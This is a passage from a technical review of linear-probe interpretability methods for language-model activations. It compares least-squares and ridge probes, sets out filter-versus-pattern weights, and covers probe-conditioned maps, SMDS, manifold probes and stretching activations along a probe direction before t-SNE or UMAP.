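In both networks, least squares had the lowest probe loss but the highest intervention loss. On Llama, its intervention loss was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Ridge roughly halved that loss, so it partly controlled the prediction. In the toy transformer, one principal direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the least-squares probe's squared weight. The standard deviation along that direction, about 10⁻⁹, is smaller than the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic on numbers near 1.

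Although Llama's top principal component has the highest variance of any direction (25,570), the ridge probe gives it little weight because it covaries little with birth year.

The main results use no train/test split, but the paper reports one check with an 80/20 split. On Llama, the least-squares loss rose from 0.05 on the training data to 0.38 on the test data, while the ridge loss went from 0.27 to 0.28. Held-out testing would have revealed this overfitting, but not the problem in the toy transformer, where least squares had a tenth of ridge's held-out loss and still had almost no effect on the output.

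The evidence is also limited to numerical targets, whereas most probes are logistic classifiers, and only one of the two networks is a real language model. The derivation shows that least squares is prone to this failure, but not that ridge will find a direction the network uses. The researchers chose λ by trying a range of values and keeping the one with the lowest intervention loss. Cross-validation on the training set, which is the usual method and the one *World Properties without World Models* (2026) uses for its ridge probes, may select a different λ. Cross-validation is enough for a map of what a probe can read, but a map meant to show what the network uses also needs the intervention test.

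*Molecules Meet Language* (2026), a study of a generative model of molecules, prefers plain least squares to ridge for steering because ridge may shrink or rotate the weight vector w. Shrinking is harmless, since it leaves the direction unchanged. Rotation is a drawback only if the least-squares direction was reliable, which requires far more examples than dimensions and no directions along which the activations barely vary. Under those conditions a modest penalty hardly rotates w, and the study's own ridge probes led to the same qualitative conclusions.

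### What a silent direction does to a map

Plotting software stretches each axis to fill the page. In Llama, activations have a standard deviation of 0.14 along the least-squares direction and 1.96 along the ridge direction. At the same printed width, the least-squares axis therefore magnifies the activations about 13 times as much as the ridge axis. In the toy transformer the ratio is roughly 20,000. Plotting the probe score has the same effect, because multiplying by the long weight vector already magnifies the activations. Stretching distances along w before running UMAP magnifies the same noise, which then affects which points are neighbours.

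The birth-year target has a variance of 1, so a training loss of 0.05 means that the scores account for 95% of the variation in birth year among the training names, which would line up almost perfectly by year on a map. On the held-out names, the scores account for only 62%. The ridge scores account for 73% on the training names and 72% on the held-out names, so the ridge axis looks worse on the training names but better on new ones. A map should therefore show held-out points, or at least mark them separately.

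A heavy penalty carries the opposite risk, because it also suppresses directions that are quiet but informative. Any principal direction with a variance well below λ/n loses most of its weight, whether its covariance with the target is real or accidental. Emneby and colleagues used a test that can separate the two cases. They found the principal directions from half of the examples, then used the other half to compute

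t = √n · cov(z, f) / (σ_z σ_f),

where n is the number of examples in that second half. For an unrelated direction, t should nearly always lie between −3 and 3. On Llama, 3,976 of the 4,096 directions fell in that range, which leaves 120 outside it, compared with about 11 expected by chance. The informative coordinate in the 1,000-dimension example would have a t of about 63 with 5,000 examples in the second half, despite being quiet. An analyst who finds such a direction should make sure that λ/n is not much larger than its variance.

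A simpler check is to fit the probe separately on two halves of the training data and compute the cosine between the two weight vectors. If the cosine is close to zero, much of w is noise. A high cosine shows only that the fit is stable, since a probe trained on confounded labels will find the same wrong direction on both halves.

### Weights and patterns

Even a well-fitted weight vector doesn't show where the signal is. Neuroscientists had this problem when they used classifier weights to locate brain activity. If one electrode records a signal plus the heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat, subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). The second electrode gets as much weight as the first, although it records none of the signal. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe,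 Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) calls such weights a filter and distinguishes them from the pattern, which gives the strength of the signal in each measurement and is (1, 0) in this example.

For a single probe, the pattern is

a = Σ_h w / var(s),

where Σ_h is the covariance matrix of all the activations, with both classes together, and s is the probe score. Each entry of a is the slope from regressing that entry of the activation on the score.

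Haufe and colleagues give a two-channel example. The class averages are 1.5 and −1.5 in the first channel and equal in the second, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), so the uninformative channel gets twice the weight of the informative one. The covariance matrix Σ_h has rows (3.27, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15). Multiplying it by (1, 2) gives (2.67, 0), which correctly places the whole signal in the first channel.

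For an unpenalised least-squares probe, the pattern Σ_h w is the vector of covariances between the activations and the target. With two classes, that vector is a multiple of the difference of means described above. The pattern therefore doesn't become very large along silent directions, even when the weights do.

On a map, the score must come from w, because w contains the corrections that cancel interference from other features. An arrow that shows how activations move as the property increases, for example on a PCA plot, should follow a, because an arrow along w could point mainly at features that the probe is subtracting. *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli* recommends using the transformed weights only for interpretation, since they aren't guaranteed to predict new data well.

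### Carrying a probe back from PCA coordinates

Analysts often train a probe on a few dozen principal components instead of the full activation. To compare that probe with others, or to use it in a map of the original activations, they need its direction in activation space. Let m be the average activation and V the matrix whose rows are the k principal directions kept. The PCA coordinates are z = V(h − m), and a probe trained on them has the score u·z + c. Yao and colleagues substitute the first expression into the second and collect terms, which gives

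w = Vᵀu and b = c − w·m.

The new probe gives every activation exactly the same score as the old one, and has no weight on the directions that PCA discarded. Yao and colleagues needed this step because they fitted a separate PCA to each of their Reddit and Twitter datasets, so the two probes' weights were in different coordinates and couldn't be compared directly. In activation space, the cosine between the Reddit and Twitter directions was only about 0.2 to 0.4, although each direction reached an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.8 on the other dataset.

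An analyst who also divides each PCA coordinate by its standard deviation must divide the corresponding entry of u by the same number before multiplying by Vᵀ. This rescaling defeats the purpose of ridge regression. Once every coordinate has a variance of 1, the denominator is 1 + λ/n for all of them, so the penalty shrinks every weight by the same factor. The ridge probe then points in the least-squares direction in activation space for any λ. The analyst should apply the penalty to coordinates that keep their original variances.

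Keeping only the top principal components also regularises a probe, with a sharp cut-off instead of ridge's gradual one. It removes low-variance directions, but these can include the ones that encode the property, as Holmström and colleagues found for language identity. Yao and colleagues kept 64 components and checked this choice with a difference-of-means probe, whose AUROC changed by less than one percentage point when they applied PCA. This is weak evidence for their logistic probes, which may depend on the low-variance components that PCA removes. The difference of means loses little without those components because high-variance ones dominate its scores.

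### When one direction is too few

A property with many values may need several directions. Days of the week, for example, tend to lie around a circle in activation space, and a single axis can't keep them in order and also put Sunday next to Monday. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) says the representation of such a concept should be complete, so that all the information relevant to the concept can be extracted from it, and exclusive, so that unrelated information cannot. An incomplete map merges values that the full activations distinguish, while a map that isn't exclusive shows unrelated differences that readers will attribute to the concept.

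Appapogu and colleagues compared ten methods on six concepts, including animals, countries and days, in four language models. For each method, they sampled points from the region of activation space it identified, moved the model's activations towards those points, and had another language model judge the resulting text. The combined score, from 0 to 2, is higher when the text mentions the concept, covers many instances of it, reads fluently and still follows the instruction. In Gemma-3-1B, the two single-direction methods scored 1.04 and 0.68. Five methods that find an affine subspace, meaning a flat subspace shifted away from the origin, scored between 1.54 and 1.59.

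Much of this advantage comes from the shift, which the single-direction methods lacked. Sampling around the concept's average activation with no preferred directions scored 1.39, and the affine methods' scores changed little as the number of dimensions rose from 1 to 16. In the other three models, sampling without preferred directions did much worse, so the choice of directions mattered more there. The shift doesn't affect a map, because moving every point by the same amount leaves the picture unchanged. The benchmark therefore supports the two demands better than it supports any particular number of directions.

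An analyst can test directly how many directions are needed. A probe for K classes has K weight vectors, but only their differences affect the predicted class, so at most K − 1 directions matter. The analyst subtracts the average weight vector from each, then uses a singular value decomposition to rank the directions by how much of the remaining weight they account for. The analyst projects the activations onto the first direction and trains a new probe on the result, then adds directions and retrains until the new probe's held-out accuracy matches that of the full probe. This tests completeness, at least for information that a linear probe can read.

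To test exclusivity, the analyst trains probes for other properties, such as sentence length or topic, on the same projected activations. A random-label control shows how much a probe of that size can fit by chance. High accuracy on another property means that distances on the map partly reflect that property. Adding directions can improve completeness but reduce exclusivity, because each one can only increase the information available about the concept and about other properties. The best choice is therefore usually the smallest number of directions that passes the completeness test.

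## Plotting the probe's own coordinates

The simplest probe-conditioned map is a scatter plot with the probe score on one axis. It takes seconds to make and shows the property exactly as the probe measures it. An analyst who prefers t-SNE or UMAP should be able to explain what the nonlinear map adds.

### The score and the largest remaining direction

A single score only spreads the points along a line, so the plot needs a second axis. A natural choice is the direction perpendicular to the probe along which the activations vary most. The recipe has four steps:

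1. Train the probe on the training activations and divide its weight vector by its length to get the unit vector u = w / ‖w‖.
2. Subtract from each training activation its component along u, which leaves r = h − (h·u)u.
3. Run PCA on these remainders and keep the first principal direction, v. Every remainder is perpendicular to u, so v is too.
4. Plot each held-out activation at x = (w·h + b) / ‖w‖ and y = v·(h − m), where m is the average training activation.

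The horizontal position is the signed distance from the probe's boundary, which appears as a vertical line at x = 0. Colouring the points by their true labels shows the probe's mistakes as points on the wrong side of that line. Plotting a new activation takes only two dot products.

When both axes have the same scale, the plot is a perpendicular projection of the activations onto a plane. This projection can shorten distances but never lengthen them, so two points are at least as far apart in activation space as they are on the plot. t-SNE and UMAP don't guarantee this. Points that coincide in the projection may still differ in the directions it drops.

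Those directions can hold nearly all the variance. In the earlier 1,000-dimension example, the score axis has a variance of 5 and the best remaining direction a variance of 100, out of a total of 2,984, so the score plot keeps 3.5% of the variance. A PCA plot keeps 6.7% but, unlike the score plot, doesn't show the class.

In the same example, each class is a column of points with a standard deviation of 1 horizontally and 10 vertically, and the columns' centres are only 4 apart. If both axes use the same scale, the plot is a tall, thin strip in which the gap between the classes is hard to see. Stretching the horizontal axis makes the gap visible, but horizontal and vertical distances on the page are then no longer comparable, so the labels should give the standard deviation along each axis.

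The plot should show only held-out points, because an overfitted probe would split its training points into two clean groups even if their labels were random.

The vertical axis is often related to the property, even though it is perpendicular to the probe. In the two-channel example from the previous section, where the best weights are proportional to (1, 2), the class averages are 1.34 apart along the probe direction and 2.68 apart, twice as far, along the perpendicular direction. The probe direction still separates the classes better because the noise along it is much smaller, but a threshold on the perpendicular axis alone would be right about 90% of the time. On the plot, the two classes would differ in height as well as in horizontal position. Subtracting the probe's component therefore doesn't by itself remove the property from the activations.

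The vertical axis can also reflect a few extreme activations, such as those at the first token of a passage. If a few outliers stretch the axis and the other points form a flat band, the analyst can leave the outliers out of the PCA or use the next principal direction.

### Two properties on one axis

A probe's accuracy reduces all its scores to one number, and two very different arrangements of points can have the same accuracy. One example is a small text classifier built as an interpretability puzzle. It detects eight properties of a short text, such as whether it mentions food or a country, each with more than 95% accuracy. At one 64-entry layer, linear probes read seven of the properties with an AUROC of at least 0.995. For the eighth, mentions of a country, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.487, no better than guessing, although a small nonlinear probe reached 0.987.

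The missing property, whether a text mentions a country, lay mostly along the food direction. Texts that mention food fall on one side of zero, and those without food fall on the other. On both sides, texts that mention a country lie close to zero and the rest lie further out. The square of the projection onto the food direction predicts the country label with an AUROC of 0.976. The two labels were independent in the data, with nearly equal numbers of texts in all four combinations, so the network wasn't relying on a correlation between them.

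Neither linear probe's result reveals this. The food probe looks excellent, and the country probe looks like evidence that the layer has lost the country information. A plot of the food scores, coloured by country, would show one colour in a central band and the other at both ends. The analyst has to try that colouring, but it is easy to recolour the same points by every available label. The example comes from a toy network with a narrow layer, so it doesn't show how often language models store properties this way.

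### Several probes at once

With two probes, the obvious plot puts one score on each axis, which can show combinations that neither score shows alone. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) trained one probe for whether a prompt is risky and another for whether the response is a refusal. They then tried to detect mismatches, where the model answered a risky prompt or refused a harmless one. These two kinds of mismatch should fall in opposite corners of the plot. A linear rule on the two scores reached an AUROC of 0.906, and a rule that could use their product reached 0.976.

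The product of two scores, like the square of the food projection, is a quadratic function of the activation. Lee and Kondor give a reason to try quadratic functions next when linear ones fail. They look for families of probe scores that stay the same, as a family, under every invertible affine change of coordinates (a linear change plus a shift). The only nonzero finite-dimensional families of this kind are the polynomials up to some fixed degree, so quadratic probes come directly after linear ones.

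With more than two probes, it helps to separate changes to an activation that affect the probes' scores from changes that don't. The k probes' weight vectors form the rows of a matrix W. If a vector n satisfies Wn = 0, adding n to an activation changes none of the k scores. Lee and Kondor define the *probe-visible quotient* as the activation space with all such directions collapsed, so two activations are the same point in the quotient if every probe gives them the same score. The scores therefore serve as coordinates for the quotient. Its dimension is the rank of W, which is smaller than k if some of the weight vectors are linear combinations of others.

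They introduced the quotient to move probes between models, and one of their simulations compares it with PCA. A 64-dimensional source space and a 128-dimensional target space contained the same eight-dimensional signal, along with up to 56 irrelevant dimensions. Five probes trained in the source space defined the quotient, and 5,000 unlabelled pairs of activations linked the two spaces. With no irrelevant dimensions, both methods carried over a property within the probes' span with an accuracy of about 0.997. With 56, accuracy was 0.991 for the quotient and 0.573 for PCA.

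The quotient also discards properties outside the probes' span. In the same simulation, accuracy on such a property was 0.519 in the quotient and 0.989 with the full activations. The loss was less complete on real data, where Lee and Kondor built a quotient from eight probes for toxicity, sentiment and various harms. They tested it on privacy violations, for which only 1.4% of the probe direction lay within the span. When they transferred the probe from Qwen-2.5-7B to a smaller Qwen model, its AUROC was 0.68 in the quotient and 0.95 with the full activations. Since 0.68 is well above chance, the quotient kept some information about privacy violations through their correlation with the eight properties the probes covered. A map of the quotient can thus show a faint pattern for a property that nobody trained a probe for, and one cannot infer from a missing pattern whether the network represents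 the property.

### Choosing a scale

The quotient specifies which directions matter but not how far apart the points should be. For example, suppose three activations have the coordinates P = (0, 0), Q = (3, 0) and R = (0, 1), and a probe has the weights (1, 1). The scores are 0, 3 and 1, and P's nearest neighbour is R. Dividing the first coordinate by 3 and doubling the second moves Q to (1, 0) and R to (0, 2). If the probe's weights change to (3, ½), the scores stay the same, but P's nearest neighbour is now Q. The rescaling doesn't affect what a linear probe can compute, but t-SNE or UMAP would start from different neighbours.

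A network can make this kind of change without affecting its outputs if the next layer undoes it. Lee and Kondor prove that, under mild conditions, if two networks produce identical outputs from a final linear layer, an invertible affine map relates their final activations. The outputs therefore don't determine the distances between a network's final activations. Lee and Kondor don't have an equivalent proof for earlier layers, where the possible changes may be more limited or of a different kind.

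So the analyst must choose a scale. Three choices are common, and they differ in what can alter the distances on the map.

| Coordinates | Do distances change if the network's coordinates change? | Do they change if linear combinations of the probes replace the probes? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | No | Yes |
| Perpendicular unit axes spanning the probe subspace | Yes | No |
| Scores rescaled to equal variance in every direction | No | No |

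Raw scores have an arbitrary scale, because a heavier ridge penalty shortens the weight vectors and pulls the points together even though the network is unchanged. Perpendicular unit axes keep the shadow property described above, so they are a sensible default for a map of one network. Lee and Kondor obtain these axes from a singular value decomposition of W, keeping the directions whose singular values exceed a threshold. Equal-variance scores suit comparisons between networks, but they stretch a direction with almost no signal to the same width as the strongest one.

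This choice matters a great deal when the two probes are nearly identical. If their weight vectors have length 1 and are 5 degrees apart, the singular values of W are 1.41 and 0.062. In a plot of the raw scores, a difference along the direction the probes share then looks 23 times as large as an equal difference along the direction that distinguishes them, so the points fall almost on a diagonal line. Perpendicular unit axes remove this imbalance, but the second axis then depends on the small difference between the two vectors. If fitting one probe to a new sample tilts it by 5 degrees in some unrelated direction, the second axis turns by about 45 degrees, compared with 5 degrees if the probes were perpendicular.

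Lee and Kondor's error bound has the same form, with the smallest retained singular value in the denominator, so they recommend a varied set of probes over a large one. In their main transfer experiment, the largest singular value of the 11 probes was only about 5.8 times the smallest. An analyst with near-duplicate probes can drop one, or average them and accept a single axis.

A two-dimensional plot can't show the scores of three or more independent probes without losing further information. The analyst can plot the scores in pairs, run PCA within the quotient, or pass the probe coordinates to t-SNE or UMAP.

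### Giving the labels a shape

None of these plots uses what the analyst knows about how a property's values relate. With dates, for example, the analyst knows that the end of December should lie next to the beginning of January. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) turn such knowledge into a hypothesis about the shape those values form and look for a linear projection that fits it.

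Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling (SMDS) begins with a target distance for every pair of labels. Let δ be the absolute difference between two labels on a scale from 0 to 1. The main shapes have these target distances:

- line: δ
- semicircle: 2 sin(πδ / 2)
- circle: 2 sin(π × min(δ, 1 − δ))
- clusters: 0 if the labels are equal, 1 otherwise

For 8 January and 24 December, δ is 0.96, so the line puts the two dates almost as far apart as possible. On the circle, their distance is 0.24 out of a maximum of 2. Logarithmic versions of the line and the semicircle replace each label with its logarithm, and a "discrete circle" measures distance around the loop instead of straight across it.

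The method then seeks a matrix M, with one row per map dimension, that minimises

Σ ( ‖M(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)² )²

over all pairs, where d is the target distance. Minimising this directly is expensive, so Tiblias and colleagues split the problem into two easier ones. They put the squared target distances into a matrix D and compute B = −½ J D J, where J is the matrix that subtracts averages. The entries of B are the dot products that points with those distances would have. The leading eigenvectors of B, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, give every training example a target position. For the circle hypothesis, these positions form a ring. Ridge regression then predicts the target positions from the activations:

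M = TᵀX (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹

The rows of X are the activations and the rows of T are the target positions, both with their averages subtracted, and α is 0.1. This last step is an ordinary linear probe whose targets are positions on a shape.

To compare shapes, the researchers measure the stress on held-out points:

S = Σ ( ‖Mhᵢ − Mhⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ )² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

A perfect fit has S = 0, and a projection that collapses all the points into one has S = 1. The reported score is −log S, so higher is better. A score above zero is not enough to show that a projection reflects the dates. If the dates are spread evenly over the year, a round Gaussian cloud unrelated to them can have S as low as 1 − 2/π, which gives a score of about 1.0.

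The held-out points are essential here because the search used at most 500 activations per task, each with thousands of entries, and a light penalty. A plot of the training points would show a ring whether or not the network had one.

### What SMDS found for dates and times

Tiblias and colleagues gave language models short texts about three people and an action, such as taking a bus on three different dates, followed by a question whose answer is one of the names. They recorded activations at the time expression, at the last token of the prompt and at the answer. The table shows the scores of the best two shapes for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, averaged over 500 resamplings of the data. The scores for shuffled labels come from a separate control test of the best shape.

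| Property | Best shape | Score | Next best | Score | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Circle | 2.27 | Discrete circle | 2.21 | 1.00 |
| Season of the date | Clusters | 6.85 | Semicircle | 6.55 | 1.00 |
| Duration | Logarithmic line | 2.94 | Logarithmic semicircle | 2.35 | 0.51 |
| Year of a historical event | Semicircle | 1.99 | Logarithmic semicircle | 1.92 | 0.72 |
| Time of day | Circle | 1.21 | Discrete circle | 1.14 | 0.99 |

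The best shape was mostly the same in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, and in Llama models from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. But it depended on the question. The same dates formed a circle at the end of a prompt that asked who acted first, and separate clusters when the prompt asked who acted in a given season.

Most of these scores are far above their controls, so the activations contain something that matches the labels. The time-of-day circle is an exception, as it barely beats shuffled labels, with a margin of only 0.07 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The evidence for any particular shape is weaker than the evidence for a match. For historical years, the semicircle scores 0.06 higher than the next-best shape. Tiblias and colleagues established the rankings with significance tests across the 500 resamplings, but with enough resamplings, even a tiny consistent difference can be significant.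 They raise the possibility that a model holds several valid shapes at once. They also note that their durations were spaced logarithmically, which may have favoured the logarithmic line.

SMDS isn't useful for a yes-or-no property. When dates were labeled by whether they fell in a warm or a cold month, six of the seven shapes got identical scores, because any of them can hold two groups at a fixed distance. The circle scored zero because it puts the labels 0 and 1 at the same point. Properties with several categories are hard to show on a flat page. Four clusters that are all the same distance apart need three dimensions, so Tiblias and colleagues fitted three and displayed two. As a result, the distances between clusters in their pictures aren't all equal, even when the fit is good.

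They also tested whether the model uses the directions that SMDS finds. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, they added random noise to the first-layer activation at the date, but only within the SMDS subspace. Accuracy fell even when that subspace had only two dimensions, whereas noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This is good evidence that the model needs the information in those directions, but not that it needs the dates to lie on a circle, because the noise would also destroy any other arrangement of them in the same plane.

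### Learning the curve from the data

When an analyst doesn't know which shapes to propose, the method in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) can learn the shape along with the projection. It assumes that an activation is the sum of two parts. One depends only on the property's value z and traces a curve or surface as z changes. The other depends on everything else in the input. "Superposition" in the title refers to this additive mixing.

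An ordinary regression probe predicts z itself. Modell's Manifold Probe instead looks for any smooth function f of z that a linear probe can predict well. It minimises

Σ ( f(zᵢ) − w·hᵢ − b )² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂ ∫ f″(z)² dz

over f, w and b together. The second term is the usual ridge penalty and the third discourages functions that wiggle. Without a further condition the best answer would be f = 0, so f must have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the training examples. After finding one function, the method looks for the next best that is uncorrelated with those already found. All of them come from a single eigenvalue problem.

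A second regression finds how the activations change with each function fₖ. It gives a vector uₖ, the average of fₖ(z) times the centred activation. In the terms of the previous section, wₖ is the filter that estimates fₖ(z) from an activation, and uₖ is the corresponding pattern. The learned curve at z is Σ uₖfₖ(z), and the estimated position of an activation h is Σ uₖ(wₖ·h + bₖ). A map can show the curve as a line and the held-out activations as points around it.

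Modell tested the probe on Llama-2-7B with the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, using half for training and half for testing. At every layer, the most predictable function was close to the year itself, which agrees with earlier work that recovered release dates by plain regression. The model also linearly encoded other functions of the year. At layer 16, after a rotation that made the top five functions easier to interpret, they roughly separated the decades. Linear predictions explained between 34% and 44% of the variance of each rotated function on the test titles. The averages therefore follow a real curve, but individual titles scatter widely around it, so a map showing only the curve would make the encoding look much more precise than it is.

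For 17,381 places in the United States, the best function was more predictable than latitude or longitude. Many of the rotated functions picked out individual states, which a plot of predicted latitude against predicted longitude would not have shown.

To check that the model uses the curve, Modell added a large multiple of the curve's vector for a chosen year to the activation at the end of a title, and recorded which release year the model then gave. This moved the model's answers towards the chosen year with some success. It worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade, and had no effect from layer 20 onwards. This experiment tests the curve more directly than the noise experiment does, because each position along the curve should produce a different answer.

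The method needs many more examples than there are entries in an activation vector, which could mean tens of thousands of examples for a large model. With fewer examples, Modell suggests running PCA first, but this risks discarding a property that accounts for little of the variance. The theory also assumes that the property is independent of everything else in the input, and release year is unlikely to be independent of genre or medium. If the property is correlated with another, the vectors uₖ partly describe that other property.

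Both SMDS and the Manifold Probe apply one fixed linear projection to the activations, and neither could have found the country property in the puzzle. When a label has only two values, every function f is a rescaled copy of the label, so the Manifold Probe reduces to the ordinary linear probe that scored no better than chance.

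## Using a trained probe to change the distances behind a map

The linear projections in the previous section show only a few chosen directions. t-SNE and UMAP use every direction, but the probed property may have almost no effect on the distances they start from. An analyst can give the probe's directions more weight in those distances without changing the embedding program. Only the relative weights of the directions matter. Both programs fit a separate neighbourhood width to each point, so doubling every distance would leave the neighbour probabilities unchanged.

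### Transforming the activations first

The most general recipe multiplies every activation by a fitted matrix B and passes Bh to t-SNE or UMAP in place of h. The squared distance between two activations becomes

(hᵢ − hⱼ)ᵀ BᵀB (hᵢ − hⱼ).

If the rows of B are the weight vectors of a few probes, the new coordinates equal the probe scores up to an additive constant. Directions orthogonal to those vectors no longer affect the map. A square, invertible B keeps every direction but gives some more weight than others.

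In an early example, *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) trained such a matrix on activations from BERT, an early transformer language model. The loss rewarded high cosine similarity between uses of a word in the same sense and low similarity between uses in different senses. At first the matrix just moved well-separated clusters further apart, so the researchers changed the loss to ignore any shift of more than 0.1 from the original average similarities.

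They tested the result with a classifier that picks the sense whose average activation is closest. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 71.1 to 71.5 out of 100. A trained matrix with 128 rows gave an accuracy of 71.2%, and a random matrix of the same shape gave 69.6%, so most of the information about word senses survived even a random projection. Without the limit on the loss, a map of the transformed activations would have had wider gaps, but the extra width would have come from the training objective rather than from BERT.

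That paper's UMAP plots of word senses use untransformed activations, but its grammar plots use activations transformed by Hewitt and Manning's structural probe. The probe is a matrix that makes the squared distance between two words roughly equal to the number of steps between them in the sentence's parse tree. Coenen and colleagues drew the grammar plots with PCA because they found t-SNE and UMAP harder to interpret.

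*Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) fitted the structural probe to English parse trees. It then took pairs of grammatically linked words from English and French sentences, subtracted one word's transformed activation from the other's, and mapped the differences with t-SNE. The clusters largely matched the relations that linguists recognise, such as subject and object.

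The probe's training data contained no relation labels and no French. Linked words are always one step apart in the tree, so the training target for each difference vector was a squared length of 1, whatever the relation. The objective set a target for the vector's length but not its direction, so clusters by direction are evidence about the network. A t-SNE map of the same differences without the probe's transformation would show how much the probe contributed to the clusters.

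### Training on odd months and mapping even ones

A transformation that the analyst fits to named classes needs a stricter test. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, trained a matrix on the outputs of a single attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention component. For each class k, they took the activation hₖ that the class's name produces, such as the word "France", and a prototype vector cₖ from the same head. They then minimised

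−Σₖ log [ exp(Bhₖ·cₖ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(Bhₖ·cⱼ / τ) ],

where τ is a constant that controls how heavily the loss penalises near-ties. Each term falls as the transformed name lines up with its own prototype better than with the others. The training uses only the class names. The test examples describe a class without naming it, as in "the country of the Eiffel Tower".

Saurez and colleagues compared PCA and t-SNE plots of activations before and after this kind of transformation. In their test on months, they trained the matrix on January, March, May, July, September and November, then applied it to the other six months as well. In both plots of the transformed activations, the examples of each untrained month clustered tightly around that month's prototype. They conclude that the matrix captured a general structure of time instead of memorising its six training classes.

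Clusters for the odd months would have been much weaker evidence. If the class averages are linearly independent, some matrix can send them to any chosen positions, including equally spaced corners. A matrix can even overfit by sending every training activation exactly to its class's corner, if there are few enough of them. Testing on held-out examples of a training class rules out this memorisation, but the labels still determined which groups the matrix would separate. The matrix was fitted without the even months' labels, so the islands for those months cannot come from fitting their labels.

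February's island can, however, come from the original activations. The loss depends on the matrix B only through its products with the vectors for the six training names. Under plain gradient descent, training therefore changes how B maps those six vectors and their linear combinations, but not how it maps any component of an activation perpendicular to all six. If the components that set February apart are mostly perpendicular to those vectors, February would have formed the same island without the training.

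Other results in the paper make this plausible. Class names often work as probe directions without training. For LLaMA-3-8B, untrained directions classified animals with 84% accuracy and countries with 83%, compared with 94% and 80% after training. Across four models and eight tasks, the trained matrix did better in 25 of 32 comparisons. (Each accuracy comes from the best attention head for that method, so all of them are probably somewhat high.) The paper reports no accuracy for the even months, before or after the transformation, and no result for a control matrix. The pictures show that unseen months can form clusters on such a map, but they don't establish that the matrix created or improved those clusters.

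Holding out the even months is also a mild test, because each falls between two training months. If the months lie around a circle, as dates did in Tiblias and colleagues' experiments, the odd months already span the circle's plane. Holding out July to December would test whether the transformation extrapolates.

The unseen-class test is easier to judge from a numerical error than from a picture. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) trains linear probes to predict city coordinates from a network's 256-entry representations, leaving out a group of cities called Atlantis. It then measures the distance between each Atlantis city's predicted and true positions, and interprets large errors as a sign that the network encodes the new cities in a different subspace. Extrapolation could also cause large errors if the Atlantis cities lay outside the region the training cities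 cover. But an analyst can compare the Atlantis error with the error for held-out ordinary cities, whereas distances in two t-SNE pictures have no common unit.

An analyst who transforms vectors only to make a map easier to browse can say so. *InfoCIR* (2026) presents a tool for exploring image searches that filters out style-related features and moves image vectors closer to their class prototypes before running UMAP. The paper describes this step as a heuristic and recommends the map for inspecting neighbourhoods, not for measuring distances. This limit is sensible because moving vectors towards prototypes creates some of the clustering in the map.

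### Stretching the probe direction

With a single linear probe, the simplest transformation stretches activations along the probe direction and leaves the rest alone. Let u = w / ‖w‖ and let γ be the stretch factor. Each activation becomes

h′ = h + (γ − 1)(h·u)u,

and the squared distance between two activations becomes

γ²(sᵢ − sⱼ)² / ‖w‖² + ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖²,

where sᵢ is the probe score and rᵢ the part of hᵢ perpendicular to w, as before. Setting γ = 1 gives the ordinary distance. A large γ makes the score dominate, and the other directions then only decide which of the activations with similar scores are closest to one another.

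In the 1,000-dimension example, where the unstretched map mixes the classes, the gap between the class averages adds 16γ² to the mean squared distance. Variation within each class along the probe direction grows as well, so the standard deviation of the squared distance between two activations of the same class is

√[8 × (20 × 100² + 979 + γ⁴)].

The table shows the first quantity divided by the second. It also shows the share of the mean squared distance that comes from the probe direction and, for 10,000 activations, the approximate share of an activation's 15 nearest neighbours that belong to its own class.

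| Stretch factor γ | Class gap, in standard deviations | Neighbours of the same class | Share of mean squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 | 52% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0.31 | 80% | 4% |
| 10 | 1.2 | 93% | 14% |
| 20 | 3.8 | 96% | 40% |

A map drawn from the first row would mix the two colours, and one drawn from the last would probably show two islands, even though the network and the probe's accuracy of 97.7% are the same in both. The islands appear because the analyst chose a large γ, so seeing them on one stretched map is not a finding about the activations. However large γ becomes, the gap never exceeds 5.7 standard deviations, and about 3% of neighbours still belong to the other class, because the classes overlap along the probe direction.

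An analyst who uses this method has to report γ and should show several maps, starting from γ = 1. The value at which the colours begin to separate indicates how little the property contributes to the distances compared with everything else in the activation. But the same γ has different effects on different datasets. A factor of 10 would be extreme for a property that already accounts for a fifth of the mean squared distance, so the property's share of that distance, given in the last column, is the better number to compare across layers or models.

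Stretching also magnifies the noise in an overfitted probe. An unpenalised least-squares probe trained on 8,000 activations of 4,096 entries each gets about 85% of its training labels right even if they are random yes-or-no labels. With a large enough γ, the training points will largely separate by those random labels on the map. Held-out points will not separate by label in this way, and the analyst can stretch them without knowing their labels.

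If the analyst also uses PCA, stretching has to come first to keep PCA from cutting the property. In the example, the class coordinate has a variance of 5 over both classes, and stretching multiplies that by γ². When γ is above about 4.5, the class coordinate has more variance than the loud coordinates, which have 100 each, and becomes the first principal component. Rescaling every principal component to equal variance afterwards would largely undo the stretch.

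With several probes, the analyst can find perpendicular unit axes for the subspace spanned by the probes' weight vectors and stretch the activations by the same factor along each axis. This stretches every direction in the subspace equally, whereas stretching along each weight vector in turn would stretch a direction twice if two probes shared it.

### Measuring distance by the classifier's output

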